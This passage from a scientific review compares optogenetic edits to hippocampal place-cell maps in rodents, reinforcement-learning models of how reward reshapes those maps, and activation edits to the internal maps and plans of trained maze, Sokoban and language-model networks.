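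The start-zone result favors the first explanation. Near the start of the track, a mouse runs fast and does not lick. If start-zone cells triggered this behavior directly, we would expect the effect while the laser was on, when the mouse was already running without licking. Instead, the mice made their mistake about half a meter later, usually after the stimulation had ended. A mouse that thought it was farther back than it was would make this mistake, because it would expect to have farther to run. Robinson and colleagues suggest that on some trials the mice were tracking their position from their own movements, which is called path integration. The stimulation could have set this estimate back, and the landmarks may not have fully corrected it.

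But a mouse that had lost track of its position might also run past the reward. Stimulating place cells suppressed other place cells that would normally have been active around the middle of the track. Stimulating neurons without place fields did not cause this extra suppression, so that control can't rule out confusion. Knowing how far the mice overshot would help. The middle of the start zone is 70 cm before the stimulation point, so a mouse whose position estimate had gone back that far would look for the reward zone at about 230 cm, while a confused mouse would have no reason to prefer that spot. The track ended at 200 cm, so the researchers propose repeating the experiment on a longer one.

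Even if stimulating start-zone cells changed where the mice thought they were, stimulating reward-zone cells could work differently. At first, the mice slowed down during reward-zone stimulation. On later trials they slowed earlier and earlier, until they were slowing before the laser came on. The mice must have learned something about the middle of the track, because a momentary mistake about position would begin only with the laser. They may have come to expect water there, although they had never received any, or the stimulation may have become something worth approaching. The early slowing stopped once the researchers stopped the stimulation.

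It is also unclear what the reward-zone cells represented, because the reward never moved and the researchers could not distinguish ordinary place cells from reward-relative ones. Using Gauthier and Tank's figures, they estimate that only one or two of the responding cells were reward cells. The number could be higher, since most of the fields that clustered near the reward on Sosa and colleagues' track moved when the reward did. If many of the stimulated cells were reward-relative, the mouse may have formed a false belief about the reward's location rather than its own, and either belief would make it lick.

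### Lasting changes to the map

The stimulation also changed the map. Before it, place fields were densest around the reward zone. After ten minutes, or about 19 trials, they were densest near the middle of the track, and some cells that the laser had not targeted had also changed. Mice whose reward-zone cells had been active at the wrong spot now licked less in the real reward zone. Across all sessions, licking there fell more when the densest part of the map had moved farther from the reward, but this relationship was weak (R² = 0.12). Trying to change one belief for a second may therefore leave the animal with a different map.

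A map can also change with no visible effect on behavior. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to make individual CA1 cells fire for 0.3 seconds at a chosen spot on a virtual track, and repeated this over 20 laps. Of the 32 cells, 25 became place cells, with fields that peaked slightly before the chosen spot. Six of the ten cells checked a day later still had their new fields. The mice licked and ran as before.

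Fan and colleagues created at most five new place cells at the same location, which may be too few to affect behavior. Their new cells also added a correct signal about position, since a cell with a field at the 90 cm mark fires when the mouse is near that mark. Robinson's laser made cells signal a position where the mouse was not. We would expect this false signal to affect behavior more, even if both experiments had changed the same number of cells.

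### Pairing a place with reward during sleep

De Lavilléon and colleagues (2015) used place cells to change where mice wanted to go. While a mouse slept, they stimulated its medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibers whose stimulation is rewarding, whenever a particular place cell fired. After waking, the mouse was more likely to visit that cell's place field. Robinson's laser could have changed where a mouse thought it was, but de Lavilléon's stimulation came during sleep and affected a choice the mouse made later.

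It is hard to say whether the pairing created a belief or a value. The mouse may have woken up with a false belief that there was a reward at that place and gone to get it. Or the place may have become attractive in itself, without the mouse expecting to find anything there. Learning theorists use "value" broadly enough to cover both cases, so calling the effect a change in value doesn't settle the question.

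The mouse's later behavior also may not show whether it expected a reward or had acquired an attraction to the place. A mouse that expected a reward should lose interest after several visits without one, but an acquired attraction could fade in the same way. Experimenters can make water less desirable by letting the animal drink first, but there is no obvious way to do the same with brain stimulation.

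The pairing may not have changed the hippocampal map at all. Robinson and colleagues point out that the stimulation probably rewarded the firing of neurons in other brain systems that were active at the same time as the place cell. This is a serious concern during sleep. *Hippocampus Leads Ventral Striatum in Replay of Place-Reward Information* describes how the hippocampus and ventral striatum of sleeping rats replay information about places and rewards together. The ventral striatum helps turn expected rewards into action. If cells there fired along with the place cell, the stimulation could have strengthened their response to that place without changing the hippocampus.

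### From place cells to reward-seeking

The nucleus accumbens, the main part of the ventral striatum, receives fibers from the hippocampus. In *A hippocampus-accumbens code guides goal-directed appetitive behavior*, Barnstedt, Mocellin and Remy (2024) tested whether this pathway carries place information used in reward-seeking.

Researchers trained hungry mice to lick for a liquid reward in an unmarked 30 cm zone on a textured treadmill belt 3.6 meters long. On the fifth day, they used light to silence hippocampal neurons that project to the accumbens, starting 90 cm before the zone. Compared with control mice, the five mice with silenced neurons licked less just before they entered the zone. But they drank the reward normally, and the number of laps on which they earned it did not change significantly. When the researchers moved the zone to the other side of the belt, the mice with silenced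 neurons were slower to learn the new location. The pathway seems to matter for licking that depends on remembering where the reward is.

The researchers also used light to activate the pathway in four other mice at an unmarked point on the belt. The mice soon started moving their mouths and slowed down, much as they would near a reward. They had learned to run on the treadmill and lick the spout for rewards, but apparently not to expect rewards at a particular place. If so, they had no remembered reward zone to confuse with the stimulation point. This result fits a direct trigger for the behavior better than a false sense of position.

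Robinson's mice may not have licked for the same reason. Barnstedt and colleagues stimulated the light-sensitive fibers in the accumbens 20 times a second for up to ten seconds, regardless of where the cells normally fired, while Robinson's laser stimulated a small group of selected cells for about a second. This pathway also probably isn't the whole explanation, because only 444 of the 5,372 neurons that Barnstedt and colleagues imaged, or about 8%, projected to the accumbens. If the share was similar among Robinson's cells, only about one of the 15 that responded would have sent fibers there.

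About 38% of the neurons that do project to the accumbens were place cells, compared with 32% of the other neurons, and their place fields were more reliable from lap to lap. They were also more likely to combine place with slow running and licking, which helped a decoder identify the reward zone. An experimenter who changed these cells to alter the mouse's position estimate could therefore make it slow down and lick without changing what it believed.

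### Rats that need the map and rats that don't

Whether these edits matter depends on how the animal navigates. In *Navigational strategy dictates hippocampal representation of space in an everyday memory task*, Gobbo, Mitchell-Heggs and colleagues (2026) taught rats to solve nearly the same problem in two ways. The rats were tested in a square arena, 1.6 meters across, with six sand-filled wells. Each day, one well contained food the rats could reach, and they had to find it and return to it 90 minutes later.

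In one version, the rats started from different sides of the arena during the day, so they had to locate the well by landmarks. In the other, each rat started from the same side all day and could remember a route relative to its own body, such as to the far end and to the right. Both groups learned to choose very accurately. But when the researchers drew curtains around the arena and removed the cues inside it, the landmark users searched almost at random, while the route users did as well as before. The route users also kept finding the well when the researchers rotated both the starting point and the goal by 180 degrees. They had to remember a new well every day, so they were not acting purely out of habit.

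In a separate group of rats, the researchers used light to suppress CA1 while each rat waited in the start box. The landmark users then made more mistakes, but the route users did not. Suppressing CA1 for the whole trial made the landmark users slightly worse than this, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their performance never fell to chance, perhaps because some hippocampal cells kept firing. The suppression was brief, so the route users are unlikely to have adapted to it the way animals with permanent damage might.

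The activity in the start box partly reflected where the rat would go. In the ten seconds before a landmark user set out, many of the active cells had fields at one of the distant wells. In route users, individual cells more often had fields at several wells. Cells with fields at the correct well were more active before correct choices, which fits either a plan to go there or a belief that the food was there. On the first trial of the day, when the rats could not yet know which well had food, the activity already favored the well they would visit first. On that trial, at least, it looks more like a plan than a belief about the food. Changing this activity might send a rat to a different well without changing its belief about where the food was.

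Gobbo and colleagues' findings in route users are compatible with Robinson's in mice, because the experiments test different things. Gobbo's rats performed well with the nucleus reuniens silenced, which shows that they didn't need its signal. Robinson's mice made the same run along a straight track every time and might have been expected to manage without their place cells, yet stimulating a few of those cells misled them. This shows that a false signal can influence an animal, but not that the mice normally depend on the cells the laser switched on. The rats might also have followed a false goal signal, just as a driver who knows the way can still take a wrong turn when a navigation device shows the wrong road.

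### Location signals in the rest of the brain

Brain areas outside the hippocampus may also hold information about an animal's location. The Transmitter's *Brain computes spatial location outside hippocampus* (2026) reports on mice born with no hippocampus and little neocortex, some of which could still learn a complex maze and remember the route. In *Cognition Without Cortex* (Zheng, Turan and colleagues, 2025), such mice took about three times as long as normal mice to find the reward, but then learned a short route to it after a single experience, as normal mice do. They could still reach it quickly weeks or even months later, and after learning one maze, they solved new ones more efficiently.

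These mice had never had a hippocampus, so their brains may have developed other ways of solving mazes. The Transmitter says it is unclear whether typical mice rely on the same circuits. It also describes other research that found spatial information throughout the brains of typical mice.

Position signals are easy to misidentify because what an animal sees, how fast it runs and whether it gets a reward all vary with its position. In *Spatial Navigation Engages a Distributed Neural Representation*, van Beest, Terry and colleagues (2025) used a virtual corridor whose two halves looked and sounded the same, so a neuron that responds only to a landmark should fire equally in both. They also varied how far the mice had to run to cover the same virtual distance. They recorded 15,694 neurons in 24 mice and tested which information helped predict each neuron's activity. The mouse's position, including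 which half it was in, helped for about 13% of neurons in an average region and about 15% in hippocampal regions. Reward helped for 16% and running speed for about half.

A later abstract from University College London with the same title, *Spatial Navigation Engages a Distributed Neural Representation*, reports that 23% of more than 20,000 neurons had a separate position signal. Neurons in the motor cortex, the somatosensory cortex (which handles touch) and the midbrain distinguished the two halves most strongly.

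These signals could be copies of information from the hippocampus, or other regions could work out the animal's position independently. If they are copies, a false position in CA1 should spread to the rest of the brain. Otherwise, the other regions would still represent the true position and could correct the mistake. Any such correction seems incomplete, at least on some trials, because the mice in Robinson's start-zone experiment still ran too far after the laser had switched off.

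An edit to the hippocampal map should therefore affect behavior most when an animal is using landmarks to choose where to go, as Gobbo's landmark users were in the start box, and least when it is following a remembered route or when other regions have reliable information about its location. If an edit to CA1 doesn't change what an animal does, the animal may still have the original belief in another part of its brain.

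## Learning models that explain why reward reshapes a map

The experiments show that rewards can change where place cells fire, but they don't explain why. Some researchers try to explain it by simulating an animal that learns to reach a reward and seeing what happens to its place fields. In some of these models, errors in predicting reward move the fields. In others, the cells represent where the animal is likely to go next. In a third group, the cells receive signals about reward from the entorhinal cortex. All three approaches can produce extra activity near a reward, but they differ in what the resulting map contains.

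### Place fields that learn from prediction errors

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2025), in *A Model of Place Field Reorganization During Reward Maximization*, simulated an animal on a track that runs from −1 to 1. The animal starts at −0.75 and finds the reward around 0.5. Each place field has a center c, a width s and a strength a. When the animal is at position x, the field's activity is

f(x) = a² × exp(−(x − c)² / (2s²))

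which is a bell curve with its peak at the center.

The fields feed two other parts of the model, called the critic and the actor. The critic estimates value, meaning expected future reward, with later rewards counting less. It multiplies each field's activity by a weight w and adds up the results. The actor has its own weights, which turn the same activity into a preference for moving left or right. The model then picks a direction at random, with the preferred one more likely.

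After every step, the model calculates a temporal-difference error:

error = reward + γ × V(next position) − V(current position)

Here V is the critic's estimate and γ is the discount, which Kumar and colleagues set to 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. A positive error means things went better than the critic predicted. Some dopamine neurons in the midbrain respond similarly, which is one reason to think the brain could learn this way.

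In simpler models, the errors change only the weights. In this one they also change the center, width and strength of every field, at a learning rate 100 times lower. If we leave out the actor, the rule for the center is

change in center = rate × error × w × f(x) × (x − c) / s²

Suppose a field has its center at 0.5, a width of 0.2, and a strength and weight of 1. The animal is at 0.7, the error is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.01. The field's activity is exp(−0.5), or about 0.607, and the last factor is 0.2 / 0.04 = 5. The center therefore moves toward the animal by 0.01 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.607 × 5, or about 0.015. This raises the field's activity at 0.7 to about 0.652, so the critic will predict more reward there next time and the error will be smaller.

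An error of −0.5 would push the center away by the same amount. This fits Mamad and colleagues' finding that stimulating dopamine neurons at a spot draws place fields toward it, while suppressing those neurons drives the fields away. The pull weakens quickly with distance. A field centered at 0.1, three widths from the animal, would move by only 0.0008, so most of the fields that gather at a reward come from nearby.

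The rule uses the weight of the connection from the place cell to the critic, and it is unclear how a real place cell would have access to that weight. In *Representation learning with reward prediction errors*, Alexander and Gershman (2021) dropped the weight from an earlier rule of this kind, and nearby fields still gathered around the reward. But their model also narrowed the fields right next to the reward, which recordings had not shown. Kumar and colleagues accept that their own model shows what such learning could achieve, not how neurons would carry it out.

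### Clustering, elongation and drift

In the simulations, activity near the reward rose within the first few trials, while the animal was still spending most of its time at the start location. Fields just before and just after the reward moved toward it. But much of this clustering came from fields firing more strongly. Kumar and colleagues measure density as the average activity at a location, so a field that fires more raises the density without moving. Most of the experiments on overrepresentation counted fields instead.

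A field's strength, a, grows roughly in proportion to the square of its critic weight, w. With the model's learning rates, a increases by about 0.02 × w², so a field with three times the weight of another gains about nine times as much strength. The fields that contribute most to the critic's estimate of value therefore become the strongest.

Elongation comes from the rule for width, which is the same as the rule for the center except that the last factor is (x − c)² / s³. This factor is never negative, so a positive error widens any field with a positive weight, whichever side of the center the animal is on. In the worked example, the width also grows by about 0.015. As the critic learns to expect the reward, positive errors occur earlier on the track, and the fields stretch backward toward them. Experimenters have seen this stretching in rats that run repeatedly in one direction.

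Learning from reward doesn't cause drift in this model, but it does allow behavior to stay stable despite drift. After 25,000 trials, the simulated fields were almost perfectly stable. They kept changing only when the researchers added small random changes to every field at every step, and the simulated animal still collected about as much reward as before.

The added noise helped when the reward moved. The researchers placed the reward at five locations in turn, for 50,000 trials each. Without noise, the simulated animals learned the first two locations well but struggled with the other three. A moderate amount of noise helped the most, and a larger amount made performance worse.

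It is less clear that moving the fields helps an animal find a reward. When Kumar and colleagues let the model adjust only some properties of the fields, adjusting the widths improved performance the most, followed by the strengths. Adjusting the centers did not significantly improve performance, and made it worse when the strengths could change too. These benefits faded as the number of fields increased. *Flexible navigation with neuromodulated cognitive maps* describes a different model in which reward had only a weak effect on place cells and did not substantially improve navigation. Place fields may therefore gather at rewards as a side effect of learning, without doing much to help the animal find them.

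### Why the fields later move backward

Yaghoubi, Kumar and colleagues used a simpler version of the model in *Predictive coding of reward in the hippocampus* to explain why some cells in their mice fired at the reward at first and before it later. The mice chose a square on a touchscreen and then ran to a port for milkshake. The simulation represents this run as a line of numbered states, from the screen at state 1 to the reward at state 8, with 1,000 place fields spread evenly along it. The path is fixed, so the model needs no actor. Errors change only the critic's weights and the centers of the fields.

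At first, the critic predicts no reward, so the only error comes when the animal steps from state 7 to state 8 and receives a reward of 1. Nearby fields gather around that point. Once the critic has learned to predict the reward from state 7, that error disappears. But the step from state 6 to state 7 now produces an error of 0 + 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95, because the discount is 0.95 and the critic still predicts no reward from state 6. Over many trials, the error moves back toward the screen, shifting the fields in the same direction.

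The number of fields at the reward therefore rises quickly and then slowly falls. Fields that start partway along the path first move toward the reward and then turn back. When Yaghoubi and colleagues set the discount below 0.1, the fields stayed crowded at the reward, because the error one state earlier is then less than a tenth of the reward and the error two states earlier is less than a hundredth. These errors are too small to move the fields back.

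The model also fits Sosa and colleagues' data, which showed no average backward drift, because each time the reward moved, new errors would arise at the reward itself. But the simulated fields near the reward moved backward steadily, while only 47 of the 225 reward cells (21%) that Yaghoubi and colleagues tracked in mice did so reliably, compared with 5% expected by chance.

### A map of expected visits

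Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed a different explanation, in which place cells represent where the animal is likely to be in the future as well as where it is now. Their theory uses the successor representation from machine learning, a table M with one row and one column for each place. The entry M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ by an animal that starts at s, with a visit t steps later discounted by a factor of γᵗ.

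*A general model of hippocampal and dorsal striatal learning and decision making* describes how the table would correspond to neurons. Each place cell stands for one place s′. The row for the animal's current place gives the activity of all the cells, and a column gives the activity of one cell across all places, which is its place field. If the animal always runs in the same direction, a cell for one spot on the track also fires at the spots leading up to it, because the animal is about to get there. The field therefore stretches backward even without a reward.

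Rewards are in a separate list, w, which gives the expected reward at each place. To find the value of a place, the model multiplies the expected visits to every place by the reward there and adds up the results:

V(s) = M(s, s₁) × w(s₁) + M(s, s₂) × w(s₂) + …

or V = Mw for short. If a reward moves, the animal can update w and leave M alone. DeepMind's *The hippocampus as a 'predictive map'* suggests that this would let the brain adapt quickly to changing rewards without having to simulate the future. The two parts could also learn from different signals. According to *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, dopamine could carry the error that trains the weights on M, while M itself needs a separate error for every place, which probably does not come from dopamine.

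Reward can change M even though no reward appears in it, because M depends on how the animal behaves, and the animal's behavior depends on what it has been pursuing. Suppose an animal stands at the start of a maze with two arms, each one step away, and the discount is 0.9. If it chooses the arms equally often, the expected discounted visits are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for each arm. If a reward on the left has taught it to go left 90% of the time, they are 0.81 for the left arm and 0.09 for the right.

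Now the experimenter moves the reward, which is worth 1, to the right arm. Even if the animal learns this at once and corrects w, the value of the start is 0.81 × 0 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. It would be 0.45 with a map learned from even choices, and 0.9 with a map learned from always turning right. The old goal still affects the animal's estimates through M, even though it is gone from w.

The value of 0.09 is correct for an animal that keeps turning left nine times out of ten. The animal can still choose correctly at the start, because comparing the two arms one step ahead gives 1 for the right and 0 for the left. But if it must first choose between going to this maze and taking another path worth 0.3, it will take the other path, even though going to the maze and turning right would be worth more.

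The animal has to run to the right for M to change. With a learning rate of 0.1, one run to the right raises the entry for the right arm from 0.09 to 0.171, and ten runs in a row raise it to about 0.62. Meanwhile, the map still contains traces of where the reward used to be. In experiments where the goal changes often, M might never settle. *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* makes this point about a task in which people search a virtual museum for a series of goals. People also seem to have the difficulty the theory predicts. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* cites an experiment in which they had trouble adjusting when the links between states changed or when they needed a new course of action.

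The list w doesn't separate belief from value either. Its entry for the right arm falls to 0 whether the experimenter removes the water or lets the animal drink its fill. The successor representation separates where the animal expects to go from how much reward it expects there. To separate belief from value, we would also have to split w into the amount of water at each place and how much the animal values water.

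### Reward signals from the entorhinal cortex

The successor representation usually starts with place fields spread evenly over the environment. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki, 2026) instead models how the fields form from the signals the hippocampus receives. On a four-meter circular track, the simulated hippocampus gets input from 600 grid cells and 600 reward cells. Half the reward cells fire just before the reward and half just after it, like the lateral entorhinal cells that Issa and colleagues recorded in mice.

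The model turns these inputs into place fields through sparse coding, which means finding a way to reconstruct the inputs from as few active cells as possible. It minimizes

reconstruction error + β × total activity

where a larger β makes the code sparser. A second layer then learns expected future activity from these place fields, much as the successor representation does, and an actor and critic use the result to navigate.

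When the reward was near the end of the track, place fields crowded there. When the researchers moved it by two meters, the crowding moved too, and some cells fired near the reward in both positions. The model therefore reproduces both of Gauthier and Tank's main findings. But the researchers positioned the reward inputs by hand, placing them at the reward and moving them when it moved. The model shows that such inputs could produce crowding in the hippocampus, but it doesn't explain how the entorhinal cells come to fire around the reward.

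The simulated animal also learned to slow down near the reward, so the model had more samples from that part of the track, which could have contributed to the crowding. A second simulation avoids this problem by having the animal move at random around a box with four objects. The researchers ran the model with and without inputs from cells that fire near objects. The fields crowded around the objects with these inputs and spread evenly without them. Crowding in this model therefore requires only inputs that are concentrated in one place, not a reward or a prediction error.

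### Predictions that tell the models apart

The table compares the models in four situations. Some of the predictions come from published simulations, and the others follow from the equations.

| Situation | Prediction errors move fields | Cells represent expected visits | Entorhinal cells signal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal has just found the reward | Activity rises at the reward | Activity is highest where the animal spends its time | Fields crowd once the inputs fire near the reward |
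| The reward has been predictable for weeks | Crowding fades as fields move back | Crowding stays or grows | Crowding stays unless the inputs change |
| The reward moves two meters | Fields near the new location move in gradually | Fields change as behavior changes | Some cells jump with the reward |
| The reward triples but behavior stays the same | Fields at the reward slowly strengthen | No change | No change |

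Recordings from the first laps would be especially useful for distinguishing the first two models. Kumar and colleagues simulated both and found that, early in learning, activity in the successor representation matched the time the animal spent at each location. In their own model, activity was highest at the reward while the animal was still spending most of its time elsewhere. By the end of training, the two maps looked similar, so recordings from well-trained animals may not distinguish the models.

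The evidence after long training favors prediction errors. Yaghoubi and colleagues found that the share of cells firing at the reward fell over weeks in mice, whereas they expect the successor representation to maintain or increase the density of place fields there. Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki did not simulate this decline. They suggest that prediction errors might act on the hippocampus through the lateral entorhinal cortex, in which case the models could be combined.

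But prediction errors can't easily explain how some fields follow a reward that moves a long way. In Gauthier and Tank's experiment, some fields jumped two meters with the water. Under Kumar's rule, an error shifts a field in proportion to the field's activity at the animal's position. A field 20 cm wide has almost no activity two meters from its center, so an error at the new location would hardly move it. Inputs that jump with the reward explain this result much better.

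Gradual learning also has trouble explaining what happens when the reward is removed. When the mice in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment stopped expecting water, 104 place fields in the last 50 cm of the track vanished. When the water came back, 61 of them reappeared within the session. A model that moves fields in small steps would have to rebuild the crowding, whereas a change in input could switch the old fields back on. The successor representation has a different problem. Its fields should change only as the mouse's behavior changes, but the map also deteriorated on laps where the mice still slowed down near the end of the track.

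Kumar's model predicts stronger place fields where the reward is larger, but Duvelle and colleagues found that place cells did not distinguish one pellet from three. This seems to be only weak evidence against the model, because the model's fields change slowly and Duvelle's rats had each arrangement for only 16 minutes. A fairer test would keep the reward larger in one zone than in the other for weeks.

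### A map shaped by reward and a map that encodes reward

Reward shapes a map if past rewards have influenced where or how strongly its cells fire. The map encodes reward if its activity now carries information about the reward that the animal's position doesn't already give. We can tell these apart by changing the reward and recording the cells before they have had time to relearn. If the map is only shaped by reward, the cells will fire as before when the animal returns to the same place, whereas if it encodes reward, their activity will change as soon as the animal knows about the new reward.

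Reward shapes Kumar's map, but by this test the map doesn't encode reward. At any moment, each field's activity depends only on the animal's position, and the information about value is in the critic's weights. An outside observer could still guess which places have been valuable, because the fields there are stronger, but this reflects past learning and would be out of date if the reward had just moved. M in the successor representation doesn't encode reward either, since past rewards influence it only through the animal's habits. The map in Kuniyoshi and Yamazaki's model does encode where the reward is, because hippocampal cells receive that information directly, but not how much reward there is, because the amount isn't part of the inputs.

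Real place cells seem to do some of both. Some of the reward-relative cells that Sosa and colleagues recorded fired more after the animal received a drop of water than after the drop was omitted, at the same place and speed. Neither Kumar's model nor the basic successor representation would produce this difference. The difference is evidence that the hippocampus encodes whether a reward has arrived, but not that it encodes how much the animal wants the reward.

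Some evidence also suggests that CA1 cells encode the size of a reward. Yaghoubi and colleagues sometimes gave their mice a quarter of the full portion of milkshake partway through a trial, and cells that fired on the way to the port responded differently before the small portion than before the full one. But the small portion came at a different stage of the task and on only a third of trials, so the cells may have responded to the stage, or to how likely the milkshake was, rather than to the amount.

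Editing a map can affect what an animal pursues even if the map is only shaped by reward. In Kumar's model, if an experimenter activates the place fields at the reward while the animal is elsewhere, the critic predicts a reward and the actor selects the movement it has learned to make at the reward location. The model does not store a belief about position separately, so the two explanations of early licking in Robinson's mice, a false belief about position and a direct trigger for licking, are equivalent in the model.

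The edit would also have a lasting effect. When the predicted reward fails to arrive, the error is negative, and the model lowers the weights of the active fields, which are those at the real reward. The critic then predicts less reward when the animal gets there. This could be why Robinson's mice licked less in the real reward zone after the laser had activated that zone's cells in the wrong place. To keep a false belief about position from changing what the animal values, an experimenter would have to prevent the animal from learning during the edit.

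## Edits to the internal maps of trained networks

A trained network's weights, the connection strengths it learned in training, stay fixed unless someone trains it again, so an experimenter can easily prevent it from learning during an edit. The experimenter can also record every unit and set any of them to an exact value, whereas Robinson and colleagues' laser switched on only some of the cells they aimed at. An activation edit, a direct change to the network's internal activity while it runs, is therefore a more controlled version of their experiment.

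### A maze network with two goals

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. They studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network sees a picture of the whole maze at every step. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. After training, when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner instead.

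Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the route to the cheese splits off from the route to the corner. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. It was more likely to pursue this goal, rather than the corner, when the cheese was close to both the corner and the split. Using these distances, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the split to the cheese seemed to matter as well as the number of steps, although an ideal planner would consider only the steps.

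About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 32,768 numbers, arranged in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid laid out like the maze. The researchers compared mazes with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels in which high values move with the cheese.

To check whether the network uses these channels, researchers copied the channels' activity from one maze into a run through another. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the activity came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels affect the network mostly through the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information.

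The researchers then picked a single position in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, and set its value to +5.5 at every step. The network often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

The researchers scored each edit by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to a target square. For a route of two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13-by-13 mazes with no cheese, the average score was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a smaller edit to all 11 channels. Real cheese on the target square attracted the network more strongly than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

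The edits worked less well for squares far from the path to the top-right corner. The network was less likely to go to those squares even without an edit, but the edits still made it more likely to go there.

### A false belief or a new destination

A high value in channel 55 could mean that the cheese is at that spot. The edit would then give the network a false belief about where the cheese is, and the network would still be pursuing cheese. The value could instead mean that the spot is the place to go, in which case the edit would give the network a new destination. Training did little to separate these two meanings, because reaching the cheese was always rewarded.

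The results of the copying experiment fit a false belief about where the cheese is better than a "go here" signal. When the copied activity placed the cheese near the top-right corner, the network went there. When it placed the cheese at the bottom right, the network usually ignored that location and headed for the top right. We would expect a "go here" signal to attract the network wherever it pointed. But the network also tends to ignore real cheese when it is far from the corner, so a false belief would explain why it ignored the copied location.

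The researchers also calculated the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese in a maze. When they subtracted this difference from the network's activity, the network often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding it did not change how often the network went for the cheese. If the difference represented how strongly the network pursued cheese, adding it should have strengthened that pursuit, unless it was already at its maximum.

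But even if the edit changed only a belief, it changed what the network pursued. The researchers copied in a different location for the cheese, and the network went to the corner instead of the cheese. Its weights were unchanged, so its rule for choosing between the two goals was the same. That rule depends on where the cheese is, so a false belief about the cheese can change which goal the network pursues. Similarly, a rat that is both hungry and thirsty might go for food once it believes the water is far away. Whether we say the goal changed depends on whether "goal" means what the network is heading for now or the rule that selects it.

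Mini and colleagues also made the network go to the corner more often. They altered a maze so that a path reached higher into the top right, calculated how this changed the network's activity, and added that change to its activity in the original maze. They suggest that the network represents the corner's priority, and that the edit raised it. But the edit came from comparing a maze with a path to the corner and one without, so it could also have given the network a false belief that the path was open.

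### Edits to a plan

A network can also represent what it is about to do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The network's designers did not build in a model of the game or a method for planning.

The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict that this would never happen. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the routes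 matched its later actions more closely.

Each layer of the network has 32 numbers, g, for each square. The probe has 32 weights, w, for each answer. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results to get the answer's score, w·g. To change the plan, the researchers added an answer's weights to g, replacing g with g + w. This raises that answer's score by w·w, which is always positive.

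They tested this on levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the correct direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors of similar size.

| What the edit changed | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
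|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route | From trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | From trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors often worked too, perhaps because disrupting the short route leaves the network with only the long one. Their success varied widely between random sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. But the vectors from the trained probes did much better in every case.

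Such a plan could be considered a belief or an intention. A prediction that the player will push a box to the right can be true or false, like a belief. But beliefs are supposed to change to fit the world, and here the network changed its moves to fit the edited prediction, as with an intention. The "never" edits are harder to classify because they might have worked like a belief that the short route was blocked, which would also make a player take the long one.

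Under both interpretations, the network still put the boxes on their targets after a successful edit, so the edit changed how it reached its ultimate goal but not the goal itself. Failed edits are less informative, because the network may have taken the short route anyway or may not have solved the level.

### A language model's map of a grid

The maze and Sokoban networks each learned a single game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a general language model represents a map when it has to navigate. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that is small by current standards. They gave it a maze drawn in text, with one symbol per square, and it chose one move at a time.

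The researchers trained a probe to identify what was in each square from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, after the maze. The probe was right for about 70% of squares, and for 75.7% in 11-by-11 mazes. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, was right for 39.1% in those mazes. The decoded map was blurry and often showed the player or the goal in several neighboring squares, but the most likely position for each was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest mazes. The map represented walls poorly.

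If the model uses this map to choose its moves, errors in the map should explain some of its bad moves. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, though some of these would match by chance. On average, 82.5% of all moves were optimal on the decoded map, but about 87% were optimal in the real maze. The real maze therefore predicted the model's behavior better than the decoded map did, possibly because the model encodes information about the maze that the probe missed.

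To edit the map, the researchers used pairs of seven-by-seven mazes that had the player or the goal in a different place and had different best moves. They copied the model's activity from one maze into its run on the other. They tried this in three layers, one at a time, at the symbols for the maze and at points just before and after the model's reasoning. None of these 456 attempts changed the model's move. Copying across all layers at once did change it, but only at the symbols for the maze or just before the model gave its answer. The move stayed the same in 144 control runs where it should have, so the copying had not simply disrupted the model.

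The edits that worked are hard to interpret as edits to a map. Copying every layer at the maze symbols is almost the same as showing the model a different maze. Copying every layer just before the answer may transfer the chosen move itself. The single-layer edits may have failed because the model could still recover the original maze from the unedited layers, much as a mouse can use landmarks to correct a false sense of position. Arghal and colleagues also think the information is spread across layers.

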